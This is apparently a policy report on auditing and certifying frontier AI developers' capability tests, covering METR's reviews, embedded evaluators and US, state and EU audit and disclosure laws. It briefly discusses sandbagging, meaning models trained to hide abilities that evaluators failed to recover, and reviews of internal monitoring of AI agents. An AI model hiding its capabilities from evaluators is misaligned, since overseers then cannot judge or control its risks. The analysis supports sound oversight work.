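METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR was sensible to use this evidence, but a certifier who has to sign before release won't have it.

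METR's later reviews dealt with automated AI research, which could make future models improve much faster. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report, which covered its models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

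This disagreement is especially relevant to certification because it concerns whether the evidence meets a threshold, which developers normally decide alone. METR published the review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date that Anthropic's assessment covered. A certificate meant to influence a decision would need to be issued much sooner.

The same day, METR published a broader study based on extensive non-public data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

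The redactions were far more extensive than in 2025, when METR found them small and justified. They may have been justified again, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. But METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, since other experts can't examine the same evidence and argue for a different interpretation. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the full evidence and publish a short opinion on whether it supports METR's conclusions.

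### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto their conclusions.

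Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. Anthropic asks them to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It is working with SecureBio and has begun discussions with Hugging Face, among others.

Evaluators inside a company can watch staff design a test, run it and discuss the results instead of reconstructing events from documents. They can also talk to many more employees than the one METR interviewed in 2025. Other developers have allowed shorter periods of deep access. METR's *Updates* describes an October 2026 review in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

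But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may begin to share their assumptions, and may find it harder to criticise people they know. Rotating the team and asking colleagues outside the company to challenge the evaluators' draft conclusions would help. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

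### Could OpenAI and Anthropic certify each other?

In 2025, the two companies each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results in August. The tests mainly covered how the models behaved, such as whether they flattered users, helped with misuse or schemed, rather than how well they could hack or help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a hallucination test. Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that a competitor can be fair, at least when each company knows the other is about to publish too.

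Unlike most evaluators, rivals have enormous computing power and employ people who build harnesses and elicit models' best performance every day. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors generally have only a fraction of a developer's computing budget, staff and tools. An engineer from a competing company might notice at once that a hacking test gave the model poor tools.

A competitor could not collect the evidence needed for a certificate. It would have to see the developer's test logs, unreleased models and internal discussions, which contain the trade secrets that companies most want to keep from each other. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from publication for this reason, so it would be very unlikely to show the same material to OpenAI.

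Rival developers also have poor incentives. A company could gain customers by criticising a rival's testing. If two companies certified each other, both might instead be lenient, because a harsh report could bring a harsh one in return. If both used the same flawed method, neither would have much reason to point out the flaw.

Rivals could still help a certifier without becoming one. OpenAI and Anthropic could each run the other's capability tests on released models and send the results to an independent auditor before either saw the other's report. Suppose Anthropic reported that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI's engineers got the same model to solve 65%. The auditor would know to examine Anthropic's elicitation, without OpenAI seeing Anthropic's files.

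### When the industry thinks outside assessment is appropriate

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment to supplement, not replace, a company's own testing. Its August 2025 report lists three possible purposes. Assessors can confirm the developer's work, use their own methods to check its conclusions, or supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks.

The forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or has reached a capability threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. Limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold. Developers should choose the timing and depth of outside assessment most likely to produce useful results, given the risk and the assessors' qualifications.

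Being selective is reasonable because thorough assessment takes time and money, and the forum notes that few organisations can do it securely. Even careful evaluators are targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

But the forum's approach relies on the developer's own test to show how close a model is to a threshold. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% on a hacking test, and its model scores 20% because the harness is poor. With a good harness, it would score 55%. The model looks safely below the threshold, so the developer arranges only a light outside check, which is less likely to find the fault in the test.

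Part of the solution is in the forum's own report, which says that reviews of a test's design are most valuable early, while the developer can still change it. If outsiders approved the harness and the elicitation plan before anyone knew the score, the developer couldn't use a low score to justify skipping the review. The forum describes what its members do or are considering, but leaves each company to decide whether to seek this early approval.

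### Nine gaps between practice and proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets a much more demanding goal. Brundage and colleagues want outside scrutiny of every frontier developer, whether or not the company thinks its model is near a threshold. They compare the assessments of January 2026 with the system they would like to see:

| Aspect | Practice in January 2026 | What the researchers want |
|---|---|---|
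| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; details depend on private agreements | Standard public reports, with reasons for any redactions |
| Access | Mostly the same as the public's; a few trials of deeper access | Similar to that of trusted company engineers, in secure settings |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort made by the best internal teams | At least equal to that in other fields where safety is critical |
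| Standardisation | Early proposals; individually negotiated contracts | Clear professional norms, with incentives to follow them |
| Continuous monitoring | Single assessments that may quickly go out of date | Constant checks, with lower assurance when a system changes |
| Scope | Mostly the abilities of models | The whole company, including security and management |
| Scale | A few developers that volunteer | All frontier developers |
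| Independence | Evaluators rely on companies' goodwill | Access and finances that are secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialised private evaluators and government agencies | Many public and private evaluators that agree on good practice |

The comparison relies partly on the researchers' own experience, because little has been published about many engagements. Three of them work at METR and two at Apollo Research, so they know the obstacles well but would also benefit if developers had to give evaluators more access.

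Access has improved most since January, at least at Anthropic, where METR's team now has close to the access the researchers wanted. The scope of METR's work has also widened, from testing single models to studying how a company monitors its AI agents and uses AI in its research. Reporting has improved less. METR can now tell readers when Anthropic removes evidence, but in its largest assessment it had to leave out most of the evidence that mattered.

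For certifying capability tests, the gap in rigour is the hardest to close by contract. A developer can offer an evaluator a desk and a helpful-only model, but the evaluator also needs enough staff and computing power to repeat important tests with better elicitation. METR's 2025 review identified expensive elicitation as a gap in Anthropic's evidence, but METR did not run those tests itself. Without the resources to run them, an evaluator can report that a developer's score may be too low, but not by how much.

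Evaluators' independence from developers has changed little. Anthropic chose to admit METR and set the limits on what METR could publish, and another developer could choose a less demanding evaluator or none. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, which should increase the number of audits. But a promise to hire an auditor doesn't give that auditor a right to see the test logs, or to return the following year after an unfavourable report.

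## Audit requirements and the licensing of auditors

Legislation can require developers to grant what evaluators now have to negotiate, such as access to test logs and another audit the following year. Illinois has enacted a law of this kind, and a more ambitious bill is before Congress. Under both, developers hire private auditors.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to have annual outside audits from 1 January 2028. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and not need an audit until its revenue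 passed that threshold.

The developer chooses its auditor, and no state body licenses auditors, keeps a list of them or approves the choice. The auditor must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed set of rules, but no comparable rules exist for capability tests, so two auditors could both comply while doing very different amounts of work. An accounting firm with a couple of former evaluators on contract might meet the competence requirement as easily as METR.

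An auditor and the developer it audits must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on its findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, but it is less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, since each expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation.

### What the auditor sees and signs

The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, it may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't expressly require the developer to keep these restrictions to a minimum. For example, an auditor who could read 300 transcripts of a hacking test but couldn't take notes would struggle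 to check the score.

The right to "materials" may also be too narrow, because the Act doesn't expressly let the auditor interview staff or run the model. A court might read the word broadly, but an auditor facing a developer's lawyers would be better off with an explicit right.

The auditor's report must include seven items:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, reports and audits;
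2. any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and what authority they have;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
6. the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
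7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The sixth item would be the most useful to an outside expert, who could use it to check whether the auditor had examined test logs or only policy documents.

The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask to see the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. But officials have no routine way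 to check whether a redaction covers a trade secret or an embarrassing finding, and the Act does not require the auditor to alert them to a serious problem.

A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. A published list of deviations would probably concern such a company more. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

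### Does the Illinois audit reach the tests?

The lead auditor would certify compliance and assess internal controls. The Act requires each large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and using outsiders to assess risk. The Act sets no minimum quality for the tests. The developer in the earlier example, whose biology test counted 120 refusals as wrong answers, could pass an Illinois audit because it followed its framework exactly.

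A determined auditor could still question the tests in some ways. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If the developer promises in it to follow NIST's guidance on automated evaluations, the auditor can compare the tests with that guidance. Awkwardly, this means that a company that makes detailed promises faces a tougher audit than one that makes vague ones.

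The audit also covers the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announced that its model could not break into company networks, and its only evidence was 30 failed attempts with a poor harness. The auditor could report the announcement as misleading. The developer would reply that it had spoken in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which the Act accepts as a defence. To rebut this defence, the auditor would need to know a good deal about harnesses.

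A developer could eventually comply with federal rules instead of the Illinois audit requirement if the state agency recognises a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires substantially equivalent outside audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". That phrase comes closer to capability testing than anything in the state's own audit requirement.

### The FRONTIER Act's two levels of scrutiny

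The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would go further than Illinois. It would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and group developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

The bill would require "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, to have an annual audit of compliance with their own safety frameworks. Its rules on auditors' competence, their financial interests and the contents of their reports closely follow those in Illinois, but it would also give auditors an explicit right of access to records, staff and systems. Its revenue threshold is far lower than the one in Illinois, so it would cover a heavily funded company with modest sales, though not one with no sales.

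A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It would need continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) as well as the annual audit. An IVO would judge both whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate and whether the developer follows them. The framework has to cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, so an IVO could reject a weak test even if the developer had run it as promised. The bill doesn't require the IVO to repeat any of the developer's tests.

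The standard for adequacy treats risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO that understands hacking tests has no special skill in estimating the value of cheaper software or faster drug research. Two IVOs could agree that a model breaks into a simulated network in 20% of attempts and still reach opposite verdicts because they value the model's benefits differently. If each IVO reported its views of the test and the benefits separately, readers could see where the IVOs disagreed.

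The bill is stronger on reporting. An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The IVO must report at least every six months and disclose any material limits on its access. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

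Officials could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and could demand the unredacted report and its supporting material. A developer that broke these rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation.

These requirements don't make a developer wait for the IVO's approval before releasing a model. A company could release a model in the month after one report and replace it before the next, so the model would never be assessed while the public was using it. The Under Secretary could prevent this by ordering an assessment after a major change, but the bill does not require the official to do so.

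### How an IVO could gain or lose its licence

An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

Each IVO would therefore propose its own methods, within minimum requirements the Under Secretary would write. This suits an immature science, since assessors could try different approaches and drop the bad ones without waiting for a change in the law. But a favourable report from one IVO might represent much more work than one from another. The Under Secretary could reduce that problem by requiring every IVO to run a few common tests.

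An IVO would lose its licence if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if it neglected its legal duties. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified posed an unacceptable level of catastrophic risk. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

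This last ground gives an IVO a reason to be right, not only to follow procedure. It may also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness in every report so that they can later point to a warning.

Visible failures will probably be rare, which limits the threat. Suppose a careless IVO assesses five developers, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure serious enough to expose the IVO's mistakes. The chance that none occurs in ten years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Officials who waited for such a failure would usually leave that IVO in business for a decade. They could catch its mistakes much sooner by using their power to have someone else reproduce its findings.

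The threat of lawsuits would put little pressure on a licensed IVO, because it would be immune from suits over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may be necessary to attract any applicants, since one lawsuit after a billion-dollar cyberattack could bankrupt a small non-profit. But it also makes the quality of licensing much more important.

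The Government Accountability Office, a congressional agency outside the Commerce Department, would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are from the AI industry and what threatens that independence. It would also recommend changes.

The bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, has not become law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September, and that President Trump continued to oppose it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

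### Licences and registers in California and Virginia

The idea of licensing private verifiers came from the states. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to set standards for AI and certify models against them. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Virginia's HB 797 takes the same approach, using independent verification organisations.

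If certification gave developers a legal defence, they would want certificates even if no law required them. But if the certifier made a mistake, the person injured would bear the loss. Developers would also have good reason to choose the least demanding certifier. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by protecting the IVO from lawsuits without giving the developer the same protection.

Under California's AB 1405, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and the public could report misconduct. A register is cheaper to run than a licensing system and would have been useful in Illinois, where officials will learn who the auditors are only from the audit reports. Enrolment would not show that an auditor was competent, although a record of upheld complaints might help customers avoid a bad one.

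Neither idea has settled the matter in California. In October, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the state still wanted mandatory audits and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

### External evaluators under the EU code

The EU's code of practice commits developers to having outsiders test their models, but it does not make those outsiders auditors of the developers' own tests. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code specifies when independent assessments are required.

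Under Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter, a developer that signs the code must normally have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect confidential business information.

The developer can do without outsiders in two situations. The first is when it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. That comparison relies partly on the developer's own test results, so a poor test could again exclude outsiders.

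The second exemption applies if the developer searches early and openly and still can't find anyone suitable. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer could run such a call but offer too little money or access to attract applicants, so officials should look at the terms of the offer as well as how long it was open.

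The code's criteria for who counts as qualified and independent are broad. The AI Office held a workshop on the question and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office has no list of approved evaluators that developers must choose from. The think tank interface wants the office and member states to use grants and competitions to build a market of assessors, and to consider expanding governments' own capacity to evaluate models.

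If an outside evaluator gets a much higher score than the developer reported, the AI Office could use its powers to ask why. A matching score is reassuring only if the outside evaluator had enough time and used a different harness from the developer's.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball, its four points include controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, outside assessment, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start.

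The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the government's Super Intelligence Force. Besides the steps on auditors, monitoring teams and minimum internal standards, Stan lists two others. By 31 December, each company will announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

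Oddly, a company must hire its auditor by 31 December, a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls in place, so it will choose an auditor before it has to know what the audit will cover. This could be an advantage if the auditor helps to make the standards specific enough to check. However, an auditor that helped to write the standards would later review its own advice, which financial auditors try to avoid.

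The board committee's first meeting is also likely to come too early for an audit report. If the standards take effect at the end of January, nobody will have gathered much evidence by then on whether staff follow them. The committee could instead use the meeting to work on the terms of the audit, and could insist that the auditor see raw test logs, report directly to the committee and say publicly if the company refuses access.

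Suppose the company's internal controls require two senior researchers to approve the elicitation plan for every hacking test. The auditor could confirm from records that both had signed each plan without knowing whether the plans were any good.

The pledge's one advantage over the Illinois law is that the six companies should have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But the Illinois agency could hardly accept the pledge in place of its own audit, since only a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits can substitute for it.

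### Who approves the approvers

Desai's criticism of the accord raises the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Other industries have answered it with a chain of checks.

A laboratory that tests drinking water can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends experts to inspect the laboratory's methods, equipment and records and to watch its staff at work. The laboratory also has to take part in comparisons in which several laboratories test the same sample. If it passes, the body accredits it for particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to test for lead can't claim accreditation to test for bacteria. The accreditation body must also meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and its counterparts abroad review its work. Inspectors of equipment such as lifts go through a similar process under ISO/IEC 17020.

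Accreditation limited to particular tests would suit AI well. An accreditation body could approve SecureBio for biology tests without implying that SecureBio could judge a hacking test. Testing applicants on shared samples is harder, because nobody knows a frontier model's true abilities. But the body could train models to hide abilities it had already measured, and ask applicants to recover them. The AI Security Institute did something similar in its sandbagging experiment, where a capable team's final verdicts were correct for only two of five models. A strict pass mark might therefore leave no accredited assessors. Publishing each applicant's results would be more practical, and would give customers more information than a certificate alone.

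Part of an accreditation chain for AI already exists. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. Accredited firms certify companies against it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified by Schellman, the firm Desai runs. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't cover whether a test gave the model good tools or enough attempts.

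Capability testing would still need a top-level accreditor. The existing accreditation bodies know how to check impartiality and record-keeping, and their reviews of one another could help a certificate gain acceptance abroad. But they would need to bring in experts in elicitation, many of whom work for the developers or for the evaluators who would be applying for accreditation.

NIST is another possibility. It already accredits laboratories in other fields through a voluntary programme, and its AI centre, CAISI, has tested frontier models for years. However, CAISI could end up writing the guidance, approving private assessors and testing models itself, all while answering to a White House that has already told it to pause its public reports.

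The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should make sure they can at least oversee private auditors effectively. That loss of independence is a good reason not to leave all the testing to one agency. But a president could also put pressure on the clearinghouse, for instance by having it reject an auditor who had criticised a favoured company.

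In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, described the work of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discussed whether turning it into a profession would help. Two months later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discussed ways to support a high-quality market, but the government that published it has since left office. Both concern AI assurance in general. Professional qualifications could help establish who is fit to lead an audit, but an accreditation body would still need to check that the auditor's organisation had enough computing power and secure facilities.

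The most credible arrangement would separate writing the standard for capability testing from approving the assessors who apply it. NIST and its foreign counterparts could write the standard, and established accreditation bodies could approve the assessors with help from experts from several countries. No single government would then control both the rules and the list of people allowed to apply them. Setting this up would take years, but the companies that signed the accord have to choose their auditors this month.

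### How an audit scheme can fail

The schemes differ in what the outsider judges, who approves the outsider and how much officials see:

| Scheme | Status | What the outsider judges | Who approves the outsider | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | Nobody; the developer chooses | A redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill | Compliance with the developer's framework, and internal controls | Nobody; the developer chooses | An unredacted copy for the Under Secretary |
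| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill | Whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | The Under Secretary, through a licence | The full report, at the same time as the developer |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The model itself | Nobody in advance; the developer applies the code's criteria | Available evaluators' reports, through the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | Nobody; the company chooses | Not yet explained |

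The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists eight factors for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system may overlook the most important ways that harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example of poor design is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

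The first failure could happen in Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its promises, so a dangerous model could reach the public because its developer tested it badly. The risk is smaller under the FRONTIER Act, because an IVO can object to the promises themselves. Under the EU code, someone other than the developer tests the model unless one of the two exemptions applies, which addresses the risk more directly.

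The second criticism applies to all the American schemes, though partly by design. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped thousands of criminals steal $10,000 each, the total could be enormous without any single incident meeting that definition. An auditor could find the developer fully compliant even if it had never tested for this kind of fraud. A narrow definition keeps the work manageable, and the assessors with the most experience of frontier models specialise in catastrophic risks. But a company that advertises its audit should say which harms the auditor considered.

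As for the third failure, a developer could use any of these audits for publicity, especially if it chooses the auditor and edits the public report. This risk is greatest under the accord, because a company can truthfully announce that it has hired an external auditor long before the auditor has found anything. To reduce the risk, no company should cite an audit as evidence of a model's safety unless it also publishes the auditor's own description of what the auditor tested, what it only read, and what the company refused to show it.

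## Legal duties to disclose tests and results

Disclosure laws are meant to work without a certifier. The developer publishes how it tested a model and what it found, outside experts read the account and criticize its weaknesses, and the state can fine the developer for lying. This works only if the account is detailed enough for experts to judge and someone can detect when it is false.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first of three state laws on frontier AI to take effect, on 1 January 2026. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases in similar rules between then and January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*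 (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national framework.

### What SB 53 makes a developer publish

A large frontier developer, defined by the same revenue threshold as in Illinois, must publish a safety framework covering the same ten subjects and comply with it, so a company that violates its own framework also violates the law.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. The report must list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers have to include anything about tests, so a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue need not mention capability tests. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow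 its framework.

SB 53 doesn't define how detailed a summary must be. A large developer could plausibly comply with four sentences: "We tested the model's ability to attack computer networks, as our framework requires. It did not reach our threshold. One outside evaluator ran additional tests. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release." This would be almost useless to an expert because it leaves out the number of attempts, the harness, the token budget and any comparison with human experts. The Act encourages developers to match industry best practice but explicitly doesn't require it.

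Timing also limits what readers can achieve. If the report comes out on release day, an expert who finds a serious flaw in a biology test can only ask the company to fix it while customers are using the model. The company's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

### One system card against the statute

Companies may use a system card as their transparency report under SB 53. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains more than the law requires. In it, the company reports that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons, and admits how unclear that decision was. SB 53 would have let the company omit this admission, though an outside expert would want to know about it.

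A reader with the tasks and enough money could partly check the card's results on ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability, by running the tasks on a released model. A higher score than the card's would suggest that Anthropic had underestimated the model, but a lower one would prove little, because the model's safeguards or the reader's harness might be to blame.

Readers can't verify the CB-2 decision, because it was a judgement on several kinds of evidence and the public can't get a version of the model without its biological safeguards. They can check whether the published reasoning is coherent, as MCNAIR did for a later model, but not what a better test would have shown. The company also keeps the complete test logs private, as other developers do when they publish system cards, and SB 53 allows this.

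SB 53 didn't expressly require Anthropic to correct the errors in its card, although a company that knowingly left an important error in place might be making a misleading statement. The Act also requires developers to disclose little about outside evaluators. Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 included METR's own account of its tests, though a sentence on METR's involvement would probably have satisfied the Act.

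### Redactions and unreleased models

A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Investigators could later demand that information. But a developer that publishes a summary can leave out sensitive details instead of redacting them, and the Act has no similar rule for keeping test logs that were never in the document.

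The duty to publish a transparency report applies only when a company gives outsiders a model to use, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach. For such models, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

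These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and a detailed account of an unreleased model's hacking ability could help an attacker. But outside experts can't read the summaries, so the office's staff would have to notice a poor test. The Act gives them no express power to demand the logs or test the model themselves.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

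The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The bill became law in March, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Its rules on transparency reports are almost identical to California's, but a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

New York's most useful addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to report the number of attempts, the harness and the token budget for every important test. California's legislature did not give its emergency office this general power.

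Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect every developer's results automatically and look for odd changes from one model to the next, but only if the summaries contain figures.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, under which companies disclose directly to regulators. A company that signs the EU's code of practice must normally send the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and provides an interim report. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

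| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| What the public learns about tests | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | The same, in machine-readable form | A summary, where necessary |
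| What officials learn about tests of released models | The public report | The public report, plus anything the office adds by rule | The public report and a redacted audit report | A full model report with samples |
| Special protection for employees who report problems | Staff responsible for serious risks | None | Staff responsible for serious risks | Workers in general, including contractors |
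| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither the United States nor the European Union yet gives a full account of developers' testing to a large group of people able to judge it. American experts can read what a company publishes but not the evidence behind it. EU officials can read much more of the evidence, but outside biologists who might spot a bad test never see it.

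### When a true statement misleads

California and New York ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk in the same terms as Illinois, and allow the same defence of good faith and reasonable grounds. All three states also ban large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

The ban works best against a plain lie, such as reporting a test that never took place. Selective reporting is much harder to prove. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 9.5% of attempts. The developer runs a test of 30 attempts five times and publishes only the lowest result. Each run has a 5% chance of no successes, so the chance that at least one of the five has none is:

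1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

In that case the developer could truthfully write that the model failed 30 times out of 30. A reader would calculate an upper limit of 9.5% on the model's success rate and believe that such a limit is too low only one time in 20, when it would be too low almost one time in four. A court might well find the statement misleading, but readers have no way to learn about the other four runs, and an investigator would need the logs or a witness to discover them.

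The fines are also small. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation is less than an average day's revenue for every company it covers, since each takes in more than $500 million a year. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. New York's legislature originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, and the March amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The laws also prohibit smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but the penalty sections in California and New York cover only large developers.

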